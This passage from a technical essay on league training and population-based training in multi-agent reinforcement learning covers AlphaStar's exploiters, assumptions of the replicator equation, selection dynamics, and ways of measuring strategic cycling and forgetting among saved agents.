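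The number of successful exploiters is still a poor guide to a main agent's strength. A third league rewarded its exploiter for avoiding hits. Its best 24-hour run produced a larger number of successful exploiters than ordinary training did, but its main agent lost 67 per cent of its duels against the ordinary league's main agent. A main agent may learn little from exploiters that all use similar attacks, beyond how to stop those attacks.

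### Leagues in 2025 and 2026

Few later projects have tried to reproduce AlphaStar's full arrangement, although Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) did so in *TStarBot-X*, at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's learning speed. Recent researchers often use "league" for something simpler. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) describes a league without exploiters, in which the learner uses prioritised fictitious self-play against frozen snapshots and one strong earlier agent.

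*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent in a league with a fixed number of places. When the current agent's Elo rating exceeds the lowest-rated member's, it replaces that member. This brings back culling by rating, which could delete the only member that can beat the leader. The agent also trains against deliberately flawed opponents and a separate store of past versions, which may reduce that risk.

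*Strategy Masking* (2025) keeps the exploiters but simplifies their schedule. Its league plays the bluffing card game Coup. Every 50,000 games, it adds a frozen copy of the main agent, then trains a new exploiter from random weights for another 50,000 games. Coup is much simpler than StarCraft, so exploiters can learn it without human examples.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) applied league training to physical racing drones. The learner trained by racing against its own past versions and a fixed pool of agents trained by other methods. In simulated four-drone races, agents trained only against their own past versions completed about 80 per cent of the course. League-trained agents completed more of it and had a faster average lap, at 4.96 seconds against 5.06.

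The test opponents in those races included agents trained by the same methods as the fixed pool, which favours the league. But the league-trained agents kept their advantage when each agent raced copies of itself in larger groups than it had trained with. In real races against a five-time Swiss champion, the league-trained drones finished ahead of him nearly every time. These results support training against outsiders, even ones not trained to find weaknesses.

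*Learning to Contest* (2026) tests learned exploiters in a setting where six agents share a resource and one may try to take more than its share. Lower scores are better, and an unprotected group scores 6. Groups trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for groups trained against one fixed greedy opponent.

League training can still produce an agent with weaknesses. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents for a fighting game by freezing each one and training a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. The opponent trained against the league-trained agent beat it in 94 per cent of games.

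Researchers have also applied the idea to language models. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, treats AlphaStar's league as the classical example of training against several kinds of opponent at once. One of the later systems it lists trains a defender against a varied population of attacking models, so that the defender does not adapt to only one style of attack. Another, AdvEvo-MARL, trains attackers against a team of agents that must resist them while doing their normal work.

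Whether a league is worth the extra compute depends on the game. Straka and colleagues' Generals.io agent reached superhuman play by self-play alone after seven days on four GPUs, while AlphaStar's league used 384 TPUs for 44 days. But Generals.io has only one kind of army unit, so a learner has far fewer distinct strategies to overlook than in StarCraft.

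## Checking a procedure against the assumptions of the replicator equation

PBT overwrites losing members while a league keeps them, so the replicator equation cannot describe both procedures exactly. When a prediction fails in such a population, the theory may be wrong, or the engineers' rules may have broken one of its assumptions. A successful prediction must also be checked against the assumptions, because if the population met all of them, the prediction would follow mathematically and could not fail. A test is therefore informative only when some assumptions hold loosely or not at all, and the tester has to know which ones.

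### Eight assumptions

The replicator equation, with the mutation term that theorists often add to it, assumes the following.

1. Offspring in proportion to payoff: a type's growth rate per head is its payoff minus the average payoff.
2. Faithful copying: a copy plays exactly as its parent does.
3. Undirected mutation: types change into one another at fixed rates, whether or not the change helps.
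4. A large population: chance events average out.
5. Random opponents: members meet each type in proportion to its share.
6. Death of the unfit: types with below-average payoffs lose share.
7. A fixed set of strategies: the payoff table stays the same throughout.
8. One objective for all: every member plays the same game for the same payoffs.

| Assumption | PBT on a fixed task | Capture the Flag | PopuLoRA | AlphaStar's league |
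|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring in proportion to payoff | No, by rank or pairwise comparison | No, by a threshold | No, by rank | No, by schedule or a 70% win rate |
| Faithful copying | Weights yes, hyperparameters no | Weights yes, other settings mostly | No, weights altered or combined | Yes |
| Undirected mutation | Yes, but training is directed | Yes, but training is directed | Yes, but training is directed | No mutation, only directed training |
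| Large population | No, 10 to 80 | No, 30 | No, 4 teachers and 4 students | 12 learners, almost 900 frozen players |
| Random opponents | No opponents | No, similar skill | No, even matches | No, by role and difficulty |
| Death of the unfit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed set of strategies | No | No | No | No |
| One objective for all | Yes for copying | Yes for copying, no for training | No, two opposed roles | No, three roles |

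Some of these failures matter little because theorists have versions of the equation that allow for them. For PopuLoRA's teachers and students, a tester can use one equation per group, each with its own average payoff. Finite-population theory covers small populations. When opponents are not matched at random, a tester can weight each entry of the payoff table by how often the two agents met instead of by their population shares.

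That last correction would be misleading in Capture the Flag. The program matches agents of similar skill, so strong and weak agents alike win about half their games. With win rates as payoffs, the equation would predict hardly any selection. But the copy step compares Elo ratings, which can differ widely, so the tester has to measure fitness by Elo too.

AlphaStar's league never removes frozen players, but one could treat a player's share of games as its share of the population. Vinyals and colleagues describe the main agents as sampling each opponent in proportion to its win rate against the learner, which resembles the first assumption. However, the program recalculates these shares from current win rates, so a frozen player that no learner has met for weeks can return to frequent play at once. The replicator equation multiplies a type's advantage by its existing share, so a rare type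 needs many generations to recover.

PopuLoRA could easily have met the replicator equation's assumption of exact copying. Creus Castanyer and colleagues built 17 ways of producing a child and tested them outside the main run, including an exact copy of the parent as a control. The main run uses eight of the others, all of which change the weights. Testing the exact copy also exposed a bug. Every copied child started at the base model's reward, whichever parent it came from, because the program never loaded the copied adapter into the software that generates answers. This check is worth running first in any test of evolutionary predictions, because children inherit nothing if the copy step silently fails.

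### Truncation and proportional selection

Suppose a better type makes up 30 per cent of a large population and the scores contain no noise. The program replaces the bottom 20 per cent with copies of the top 20 per cent. In the first three rounds it copies only the better type and replaces only the worse type, so the better type's share rises to 50, 70 and then 90 per cent. The fourth round removes the remaining 10 per cent. The size of the advantage does not affect this result, because a member's rank is the same whether it leads by 0.001 or by 10.

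Now suppose the program replaces the whole population each round and draws every new member's parent with probability proportional to exp(fitness). If the better type's fitness is higher by 0.05, its share after one round is

0.3e^0.05 / (0.3e^0.05 + 0.7) = 0.311.

Each round multiplies the ratio of the better type to the other by e^0.05, exactly as the replicator equation does in one unit of time when payoffs are constant. The better type reaches half the population after 17 rounds and 90 per cent after 61.

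The difference is even larger when the better type is new and still rare. Truncation doubles its share every round while that share is below 20 per cent, so the type grows from 1 per cent to more than half the population in six rounds. Exponential selection with an advantage of 0.05 takes 92 rounds to produce the same growth.

Truncation changes only the speed on a fixed task with two types, but it can change the outcome in a game. The table shows how the percentage of each type in a large Rock Paper Scissors population changes under the same 20 per cent rule, again without noise.

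| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 2 | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the first round, Paper earns the most and Scissors the least, so copies of Paper replace most of the Scissors players. Rock is gone by the fourth round, and no remaining type beats Scissors. Under the replicator equation, the same population would repeatedly return to its starting shares. Rock's disappearance does not depend on chance, so if a PBT population loses one type from a ring of types that each beat the next, that does not refute the prediction of cycling.

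Noise in the scores makes truncation gentler. Let the noise be normally distributed with standard deviation s, and let the better type's advantage d be small compared with s. The 20 per cent rule then changes its share x by about

0.56 (d/s) x(1 − x)

per round, which is the replicator equation for two types apart from the constant. An advantage of a tenth of s takes the better type from 30 to 31.2 per cent. A tester who has measured the noise can therefore work out whether truncation is acting abruptly or nearly in proportion to payoff.

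By contrast, under the likelier reading of the threshold rule in Capture the Flag, a lead of less than 74 rating points per agent triggers no copying, so a slight improvement cannot spread by selection.

Exponential selection can also change a population abruptly, because its strength depends on the units of fitness. Borghi and colleagues multiply fitness by a selection pressure α, which they set to 100 in their simplest experiments. At that setting, a fitness advantage of 0.05 raises the better type's share from 30 to 98 per cent in one round.

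With an advantage of 0.05 and no multiplier, the populations in the table are too small for the effect of selection to be distinguishable from chance. If a program draws 30 new members at random, a type with an expected share of 31 per cent typically ends up about 8 percentage points above or below that share. Selection adds only 1.1 points, and the population would need about 1,900 members to reduce the random variation to that size.

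### Inheritance of learned weights

A copy in PBT inherits what its parent has learned, so selection and training both change the population's average score. To separate the two effects, a tester can record the average just before and just after each copy step. The change at the copy step comes from selection, and the change between copy steps comes from training, including any effect of the mutated hyperparameters.

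Copying and training can change fitness in opposite directions, as a small experiment by Borghi and colleagues shows. They gave 100 agents the same hill as in the example of the two workers, with its peak where both weights are zero, but here one hyperparameter shifts the point towards which training moves the weights. Every 50 training steps, the copy step sharply raised the median fitness. Fitness then fell until the next copy step, because mutation had given the agents slightly wrong targets and training moved their weights towards those targets.

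Training usually improves the score, which makes it a kind of directed variation, whereas mutation in the replicator equation is blind. Suppose half the population plays Rock and a quarter each plays Paper and Scissors. Blind mutation turns equal numbers of Rock players into Paper and Scissors players, which pushes the population towards the even mixture. A learner facing that population finds that Paper earns 0.25 per game and Scissors loses 0.25, so it moves towards Paper and away from Scissors. Learning can therefore drive a cycle that blind mutation would damp, and a tester who modelled training as a high mutation rate would predict the wrong effect.

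With directed variation, a behaviour can also spread without copying if many agents learn it at the same time. One lineage can also take over the population while its behaviour keeps changing. The log of copy steps records only ancestry, so the tester must also play saved agents against each other to find out which strategies spread. In PopuLoRA, according to Creus Castanyer and colleagues, mutation and crossover only rearrange existing adapters, and new behaviour comes from the gradient updates that follow. Selection in PopuLoRA therefore acts mostly on differences that training has produced.

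Jaderberg and colleagues mention some older evolutionary algorithms that do not pass on learning. These evolve a network's initial weights, structure and hyperparameters, while each network learns its final weights for itself. Such methods are closer to the textbook theory, because what a parent learns affects how many offspring it has but not what they inherit. They also require much more computation, since every generation has to train from the beginning.

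### A selection-mutation equation for PBT

Borghi and colleagues derive the replicator equation, with mutation, from a simplified version of PBT. Each agent has weights θ and hyperparameters h, and its fitness F(θ, h) depends only on these. Training updates the weights by gradient descent on a loss function, with random noise added. From time to time the program replaces an agent chosen uniformly at random. The replacement copies the weights of a donor drawn with probability proportional to exp(F), and it gets the donor's hyperparameters plus a random change. If three agents have fitness 1, 2 and 3, their chances of being the donor are 9, 24 and 67 per cent.

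The next step is to let the number of agents grow without limit and the interval between copy steps shrink to zero. Borghi and colleagues prove that the population then stops behaving randomly. Its distribution f over weights and hyperparameters follows

∂f/∂t = T[f] + E[f],

where T describes training and E describes copying and mutation. The proof requires training noise of constant strength, and a fitness that is bounded and has no infinitely steep slopes.

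They then assume that training is much faster than selection. Between copy steps, the weights of every agent have time to settle into a distribution that depends only on its hyperparameters. Each setting h therefore has an effective fitness

F̄(h) = log(average of exp(F) over the settled weights),

and the weights drop out of the problem. Because the formula averages exponentials, erratic settings have an advantage. A setting that gives fitness 0 half the time and 2 the other half has an effective fitness of 1.43, while one that always gives 1 has an effective fitness of 1. Copying favours lucky results, and an erratic setting produces more of them.

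Finally, they let selection and mutation become weak. The share ρ(h) of agents with setting h then follows

∂ρ/∂t = ρ(F̄ − average F̄) + (σ²/2)Δρ.

The first term is the replicator equation for a continuous range of types. The second is mutation of strength σ, which spreads agents to neighbouring settings by diffusion. The model before this last step matches the replicator equation closely only when selection is weak. When the better type has a 30 per cent share and an advantage of 0.05, its share grows at a rate of 0.0106 in that model and 0.0105 in the replicator equation. With an advantage of 5, the rates are 0.68 and 1.05.

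Only the large-population limit has been proved. The fast-training and weak-selection steps are formal calculations that assume, without proof, that the equations behave well in the limit.

A second theorem describes where the population ends up once training is fast. It assumes that there is a single best setting h* and that the initial population includes settings arbitrarily close to it. Effective fitness must also drop clearly away from h*, and far away it must keep falling roughly with the square of the distance. If selection is strong enough, the population's mean setting then approaches h* at an exponential rate, to within any chosen tolerance. A mean that starts at distance 1 from h* gets within 0.1 in about 5.3 units of time, during which the program replaces each agent about five times. The theorem covers only the mean, and mutation keeps the individual agents spread out around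 it.

The results can't be combined into one proof because their assumptions conflict. Convergence requires strong selection, but the replicator equation appears only when selection is weak. The large-population theorem requires bounded fitness, while the convergence theorem requires fitness that falls without limit, so no fitness function satisfies both. A win rate, for example, always lies between 0 and 1, so it meets the first requirement but not the second.

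### Experiments and real PBT

Borghi and colleagues checked the two limits on the hill with the shifted target. When they increased the number of agents from 1,000 to 10,000 and then to 100,000, the distribution of hyperparameters became steadily smoother, as the large-population theorem predicts. They also ran 20, 50 and 100 training steps per copy step and compared the results with those of a simplified program that skips training and draws the weights directly from their settled distribution. The results moved closer to the simplified program's as the number of training steps increased.

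A harder landscape has four equally good peaks, which violates the condition that there is a single optimum. A population of 100,000 agents ended up concentrated around one of them. Selection may not have caused this, because all the agents started near the origin, where the slope leads most of them to that peak anyway.

For a more realistic test, Borghi and colleagues trained 500 networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, and tuned three hyperparameters by truncation selection. After 30 copy steps, the successful settings had gathered in one region, more tightly when mutation was weaker. Averaging each agent's score over more episodes also made progress faster and steadier, which is consistent with selection acting on average fitness. But nobody can calculate the effective fitness of these networks, so the experiment couldn't compare the population's path with the one the equation predicts.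 It also used a copying rule that neither theorem covers. They note that one can derive a similar equation for ranked selection, at least formally, but leave the rigorous analysis for later.

Real PBT also differs from the model in having populations of tens instead of thousands and in picking recipients for their low scores. Borghi and colleagues suggest choosing recipients with probability proportional to exp(−F). In the example with an advantage of 0.05, this would about double the rate at which the better type grows.

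The assumption of fast training is the most doubtful. If weights always settled before the next copy step, copying hyperparameters alone would work as well as copying both. In the 2017 experiments on DeepMind Lab, copying hyperparameters alone did worse on all four levels. The networks were still learning when the program copied them. The fast-training limit, in which PBT follows a simple equation, therefore leaves out the inheritance of learned weights, which produced much of the benefit.

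Fitness in the model also never depends on the other agents, so neither theorem applies to Capture the Flag or PopuLoRA. Covering them would require redefining F as an average payoff against the current population, and there might then be no fixed best setting for the population to approach.

### Learning rules that follow the replicator equation

The replicator equation can also describe a single agent. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that a simple rule of trial-and-error learning follows it when the learning steps are small. The agent plays each action i with probability x_i. If it plays i and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1, it adds ηu(1 − x_i) to x_i and subtracts ηux_j from every other probability x_j, where η is the step size. Let f_i be the average payoff of action i. The agent raises x_i when it plays i and lowers it when it plays anything else, so the expected change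 is

x_i ηf_i(1 − x_i) − Σ x_j ηf_j x_i = ηx_i(f_i − f̄),

with the sum over all actions j other than i. This is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. If η is 0.01 and the better of two actions earns 0.05 more, its probability takes about 100 games to rise from 30 to 31 per cent.

Here x_i is a probability within one agent, and no agent copies another or dies. Small learning steps average out the random results of single games, so the rule does not need a large population. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) accordingly treats vanishing learning steps and an unbounded population as separate limits.

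Most reinforcement learning does not follow this rule. Suppose an agent has one adjustable score per action, turns the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula, and follows the gradient of its average payoff. With two actions, the better one's probability x then grows at a rate proportional to

2x²(1 − x)²

instead of x(1 − x). The extra factor, 2x(1 − x), is 0.5 when the actions are equally likely and only 0.02 when the better one has a probability of 1 per cent. A good but rare action therefore catches on far more slowly than the replicator equation predicts. In a neural network, the same weights affect many situations at once, which takes learning further from the equation.

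In a population of learners, strategies can cycle because agents copy one another or because each agent keeps adjusting to its opponents. To find out which, an experimenter can run the population twice from the same saved agents, once with training but no copying and once with copying but no training. A cycle in the first run comes from learning alone. The second run is a useful check on the program because the strategies are fixed, so the payoff table and the copying rule largely determine the result.

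The full run may still differ from both. Garrido-Merchán points out that a learner faces a fixed problem only while the other agents are frozen. When the other agents learn too, the payoffs of its actions change, and every copy step changes them again.

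## Testing for cycling

A tester has to establish that the population cycles before asking whether copying or learning drives the cycle. The evidence has to come from matches between saved agents, because swings in a score are not enough, as the oscillating solve rates of PopuLoRA's students illustrate. Researchers take three main measurements from such matches. The payoff table below illustrates how they differ, using invented win rates, in per cent, for five versions of one agent saved in order during training.

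| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | – | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Version 2 | 90 | – | 20 | 75 | 30 |
| Version 3 | 95 | 80 | – | 20 | 10 |
| Version 4 | 90 | 25 | 80 | – | 20 |
| Version 5 | 95 | 70 | 90 | 80 | – |

Version 1 loses to all the others, and version 5 beats them all. Among the remaining three, version 3 beats version 2, version 4 beats version 3, and version 2 beats version 4.

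### Counting loops

One can count loops of three agents with a matrix A that has a 1 wherever the row agent's win rate reaches a chosen threshold and a 0 everywhere else. The diagonal of A³ gives the number of these loops that pass through each agent. Here it is 1 for versions 2, 3 and 4 and 0 for the others. Each loop is counted once for each member, so the total of 3 means there is one loop. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) use this method in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They note that it fails for longer loops, because higher powers of A also count routes that visit an agent twice. This hardly matters if every pairing has a winner and the threshold is 50 per cent, because any longer loop then implies a loop of three.

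A higher threshold removes loops that rest on narrow or lucky wins. The loop in the table remains at a threshold of 70 per cent but not at 80, because version 2 beats version 4 only 75 per cent of the time. The number of games matters as much as the threshold. Suppose each pair among 900 equally good players plays ten games. A player wins at least seven of the ten 17 per cent of the time, so about 1 per cent of all triples, or 1.2 million, form a loop at the 70 per cent threshold by luck alone. With 100 games per pair, there would be practically none.

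A loop in a payoff table also proves only that the game allows cycling among the stored agents, which may come from separate lineages. The population may not have followed that loop. The other two measurements account for the order in which the agents appeared.

### Tracking the equilibrium mixture

Each time the program saves a new version, the tester computes the equilibrium mixture of all versions so far and records each one's weight.

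| Versions saved | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 4 | Weight on 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | | | | |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 100% | | | |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% | | |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 35% | 29% | 35% | |
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

As long as each version beats all the earlier ones, the newest takes all the weight. When version 4 is added, weight returns to version 2, which version 4 cannot beat. If training kept cycling, old versions would keep their weight indefinitely. Here version 5 breaks out of the loop and the weight moves to it, although the loop count stays at one.

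This measurement doesn't reflect how large a version's advantage is. A version that beat each of the others 51 per cent of the time would also get all the weight, so noisy results can move the whole mixture from one version to another.

### The worst result against the past

Forgetting is easier to measure. For each version, the tester records its lowest win rate against any earlier version. These rates are 90 per cent for version 2, 80 for version 3, 25 for version 4 and 70 for version 5. The drop to 25 means that version 4 has lost the ability to beat version 2. The four rates average 66 per cent, which hides the drop, so a tester should plot each version separately.

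If each version beats the one before it, a worst result below 50 per cent also proves that there is a loop, because the new version loses to an old version that it is connected to by a chain of wins.

Researchers who evolved competing robots and programs used similar measurements long before league training. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes CIAO plots, which Cliff and Miller introduced in 1995 to show how each generation performs against opponents from earlier generations. A master tournament adds opponents from later generations. The same paper recommends testing agents against opponents from a separate run of the experiment, as Miconi proposed in 2009. Those opponents had no part in the training, so a good result against them is stronger evidence of general progress.

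The dominance tournament, which Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced in 2002, requires less computation. It keeps a list of champions and adds a new one only if it beats every champion already on the list. In the example, versions 1, 2, 3 and 5 qualify, but version 4 does not because it loses to version 2. The list cannot contain a loop, so its length measures progress rather than cycling. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) points out that a master tournament lacks this property. Such a tournament ranks a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents above one that beats 498, even if the lower-ranked strategy wins when the two meet.

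Wrong predictions from Elo ratings cannot replace these tests, because Elo can rank players wrongly even when there are no cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) show this in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose player 1 beats both player 2 and player 3 in 55 per cent of games, while player 2 beats player 3 in 95 per cent. The results are transitive and player 1 is the best, but Elo ranks player 2 first because it beats player 3 so often.

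### Loops and forgetting in AlphaStar's league

Vinyals and colleagues counted loops among the almost 900 players of AlphaStar's league, defined as three players who each beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. About 3,000,000 loops involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents. Part of the gap arises because exploiters outnumbered main agents. If about 280 of the players were frozen main agents, as the training schedule implies, 117 million possible triples included an exploiter and 3.6 million contained only main agents. Loops then made up 1 in 39 of the triples with an exploiter and 1 in 18,000 of those without, so they were still more than 400 times as common when an exploiter was involved.

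StarCraft therefore has plenty of cyclic structure, which the league's exploiters found and the main agents mostly avoided. In matches between Protoss players, newer main agents consistently beat exploiters and older main agents.

The league's equilibrium mixture put most of its weight on recent players throughout training, which Vinyals and colleagues interpret as a sign that there was little forgetting or cycling. They give the example of player 40, which joined on day 20, had weight in the mixture from the start, and lost all of it five days later, when newer agents dominated it. Each main agent added about ten frozen copies in those five days. In a strict hierarchy, player 40 would have lost its weight as soon as a better player arrived, so the top of the league probably contained some short-lived loops.

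To measure forgetting, Vinyals and colleagues trained main agents without exploiters under four rules for choosing opponents. They recorded the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against the past |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritised past versions | 1540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| Prioritised past versions only | 1273 | about 70% |
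| Even mixture of past versions | 1143 | about 70% |

Elo ratings alone showed almost no difference between self-play and the top agent. Self-play came within 21 points of the best rating, which on AlphaStar's scale means losing 51 per cent of games to the top agent. But at a typical moment in training, the self-play agent lost most of its games against one of its own predecessors. All three rules that included past opponents prevented most of this forgetting. Training only against past opponents made the agents much weaker, probably because they practised too little against opponents of their own strength.

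The self-play result fits the prediction that a population that trains only against its current members will cycle in a cyclic game. It isn't proof, because an agent can forget how to beat an old strategy without ever returning to the strategy that beat it. The runs, at 10 billion steps each, were also too short for a slower cycle to appear.

Two recent projects also publish similar tables. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton game, later versions of the learner usually beat earlier ones, but some remain vulnerable to an older style. After training switched from recent opponents to a broader selection, the learner won most of its games against many of its earlier versions. *VGC-Bench* (2025) compares agents for competitive Pokémon, where each player brings a team of creatures. Its win-rate tables became more transitive as the number of teams used in training rose from 1 to 30.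 The agents came from different training methods rather than successive stages of one run, so this result concerns the structure of the game, not cycling over time.

### Why long games contain enormous loops

Czarnecki and colleagues propose that the games people play for fun share a structure shaped like a spinning top. Height represents general skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in loops. The top is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to nearly everyone, and wide in the middle because there are very many ways to play with moderate skill.

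They prove that the middle is extremely wide. The proof relies on players sending each other messages through their moves. Suppose each player can convey n bits of information before the game reaches a point where a win or a loss is no longer possible. Then one can build 2ⁿ strategies, give each a number, and choose in advance who should beat whom:

1. Write down any table of wins and losses among the 2ⁿ strategies.
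2. Each strategy spends its opening moves spelling out its own number in code.
3. Each reads the opponent's number and looks up the pair in the table.
4. Both then play so that the result in the table comes about, with the designated loser helping.

Since the table can be anything, it can be one giant loop. In Go, Black and White can each fill their own half of the board with 180 stones, leaving only the central point empty. The order in which a player places these stones can convey about 1,000 bits. Black then either plays the central point and wins, or resigns. Go therefore contains a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. For a ten-minute game of StarCraft, Czarnecki and colleagues estimate at least 36,000 bits, assuming 60 small, harmless actions per second. Tic-tac-toe allows only 5.58 bits, enough for any table of 47 strategies, and Rock Paper Scissors allows none, because the first move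 ends the game.

No sensible player would use these strategies, since they require losing on purpose half the time. The theorem proves that the loops exist but doesn't show that training would enter them. It also explains why the spinning top should narrow towards the upper end, because a player who has to make good moves has fewer moves to spare for sending messages. When Czarnecki and colleagues limited tic-tac-toe players to those that search a certain number of moves ahead, the guaranteed loop length fell quickly as the search became deeper.

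### Nash clustering

Czarnecki and colleagues measure the shape of a real game by sorting its strategies into layers, a procedure called Nash clustering. They compute the equilibrium mixture of all the strategies, and the strategies with positive weight form the top cluster. They remove these, compute the equilibrium of the rest to get the next cluster, and repeat until no strategies remain. If a game has several equilibria, they use the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

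In the five-version table, the equilibrium consists of version 5 alone, so version 5 is the top cluster. Without version 5, the equilibrium mixes versions 2, 3 and 4, which form the next cluster. Version 1 is the lowest cluster. The cluster sizes from top to bottom are 1, 3 and 1, which form the shape of a small spinning top.

A higher cluster never has a negative relative population performance against a lower one, although individual members may lose. Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that if a population contains a whole cluster, any new agent that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. This is because an agent that beats every member also beats the cluster's equilibrium mixture, which no agent in that cluster or a lower one can do.

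For example, only version 5 beats all of versions 2, 3 and 4, so an agent must improve all round to beat a population that contains those three. But version 2 also beats version 4, so an agent could beat a population that contains only version 4 by reverting to version 2.

The theorem covers a single step and doesn't guarantee that the population will contain all of the next cluster up. In a large game, nobody knows which strategies make up a cluster. The theorem supports keeping a varied set of opponents near the learner's own level, as AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to provide, but it doesn't specify how many are enough.

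### Critical population size

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the idea on small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 boards. For each game, they created about 1,000 different players from search programs of varying depths, including some that tried to lose, and computed the payoff table. They also analyzed payoff tables from AlphaStar's league and several artificial games. Cluster sizes peaked at intermediate skill in all the games that people play. In Colonel Blotto, clusters kept growing as skill rose, because the best players must mix over every rearrangement of the same division of coins.

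They then simulated training on these tables. The population starts with the k weakest players. At each step, a new player that beats the current population on average replaces the oldest member. If several players qualify, the program picks the weakest, which prevents a lucky jump to the top.

In the five-version table, a population of one cycles under this rule. It moves from version 1 to version 3, then to 4, to 2 and back to 3, and never reaches version 5 because a weaker player always qualifies. A population of two reaches version 5 and keeps it. For example, when the population is versions 3 and 4, version 2 no longer qualifies because its win rates against them, 20 and 75 per cent, average less than 50 per cent.

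The board games behaved in much the same way. Small populations cycled, and somewhat larger ones improved for a while before settling into a cycle at a higher level. Above a critical size, the population reached the strongest players in almost every experiment. In an artificial game where Elo ratings predict every result correctly, a population of one was enough.

In the disc game, no population size stopped the cycling. Unless the opponents' average position is exactly at the centre, some agent beats them on average, and no agent beats all the others.

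These populations resemble a limited stock of past opponents more than a PBT population, because no member copies another and the program picks each newcomer from a fixed list instead of training it. The experiment supports the claim that enough varied opponents can stop cycling in a game with a narrow top. It does not show how many members PBT would need, since copying can leave a population of 30 with only a few distinct strategies.

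### Human chess records

Search programs may play differently from people, so Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in more than a billion human games from the websites Lichess and FICS. For Lichess, they sampled 120,000 games from each month between 2013 and 2020. They treated each narrow band of player ratings as one strategy and calculated how each band scored against every other.

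In every year, both the cluster sizes and the number of three-band loops peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and fell on either side. In a simulation that used Czarnecki and colleagues' replacement rule, populations of 50 or more reached the strongest bands. The largest clusters had about 50 members.

The method weakens this evidence. A rating band contains thousands of people with different styles, so a loop between bands is not a loop between strategies. Where two bands had played no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used the result that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions cannot form a loop. These missing pairings are most likely at extreme ratings, where there are few players. Neighbouring bands in the middle have nearly even results, so chance can decide which band comes out ahead. Both effects would produce a wide middle and narrow ends even if chess were perfectly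 transitive.

Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that loops may explain why so many players get stuck between 1300 and 1700, since a player at that level faces many styles that counter their own. But Lichess gives every new player a rating of 1500, which by itself would put many players in that range. *JiangJun* (2023) uses the same kind of clustering and reports a spinning-top shape for human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

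### Why AlphaStar's main agents rarely formed loops

One possible reason the main agents' results were nearly transitive is that the agents started from networks that imitate good human players. This may have placed them high on the spinning top, where there are few loops. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that a strong start reduces the need for elaborate ways of choosing opponents.

A strong start can't be the whole explanation. The self-play agent in the forgetting experiment used the same human data and the same penalty for straying from human play. A similar penalty stops cycling in regularised self-play, but this agent still forgot how to beat its predecessors. The exploiters also started from networks trained to imitate human play, and they took part in millions of loops. They may have had less time to improve and so stayed at skill levels where loops are more common. But results from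 human professionals suggest that skill alone doesn't remove loops in StarCraft. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 1.7 million tournament games and found StarCraft less transitive than chess between strong players. They combined each player's results across the three races, which could hide some loops or create others.

The evidence for the league's design is stronger. The forgetting experiment compared four rules that differed only in how they chose opponents, and adding past versions raised the worst win rate from 46 to about 70 per cent. The experiment had no exploiters, so it supports training against past versions but does not show what exploiters add.

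A third explanation is that the payoff table partly reflects how the agents were trained. Each main agent trained to beat its predecessors, which never trained against it. Newer agents would therefore tend to beat older ones even in a highly cyclic game. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge this effect in their own analysis of AlphaStar's table. They would have expected only the upper half of a spinning top, since no AlphaStar agent tries to lose, but the lower half also appeared because every later agent had practised beating the earliest ones. They conclude that the table describes the agents AlphaStar produced and not necessarily StarCraft itself.

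The main agents' hierarchy partly reflects the league's design, since training against past versions teaches an agent to beat them. But this can't fully explain the contrast with exploiters, because league exploiters also trained against all past players and still formed loops. They had far less time to train and were sometimes reset to their starting point, whereas main agents kept everything they learned. Training against predecessors seems to produce a hierarchy only when a learner has time to beat them all and isn't reset.

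The main agents may also have formed few loops because they were alike. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, describe each agent by a list of traits and assume that results change smoothly with them. For two agents x and y close to a point z, the advantage of x over y is approximately

r(x) − r(y) + (x − z)ᵀH(y − z),

where r is a rating and the matrix H describes how the two agents' traits interact. Only the last term can create loops. If all the agents move twice as close to z, differences in rating typically halve, but the last term shrinks to a quarter. A population of near relatives therefore comes ever closer to a perfect hierarchy. The exception is a population gathered around an equilibrium inside the range of possible traits. The rating is flat there, so its differences shrink as fast as the last term and loops can survive.

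Successive main agents came from three unbroken lineages, so they were probably more alike than exploiters that kept restarting. Similar agents tend to play even matches, and a loop of even matches falls below the 70 per cent threshold, so the count of 200 may leave out many weaker loops.

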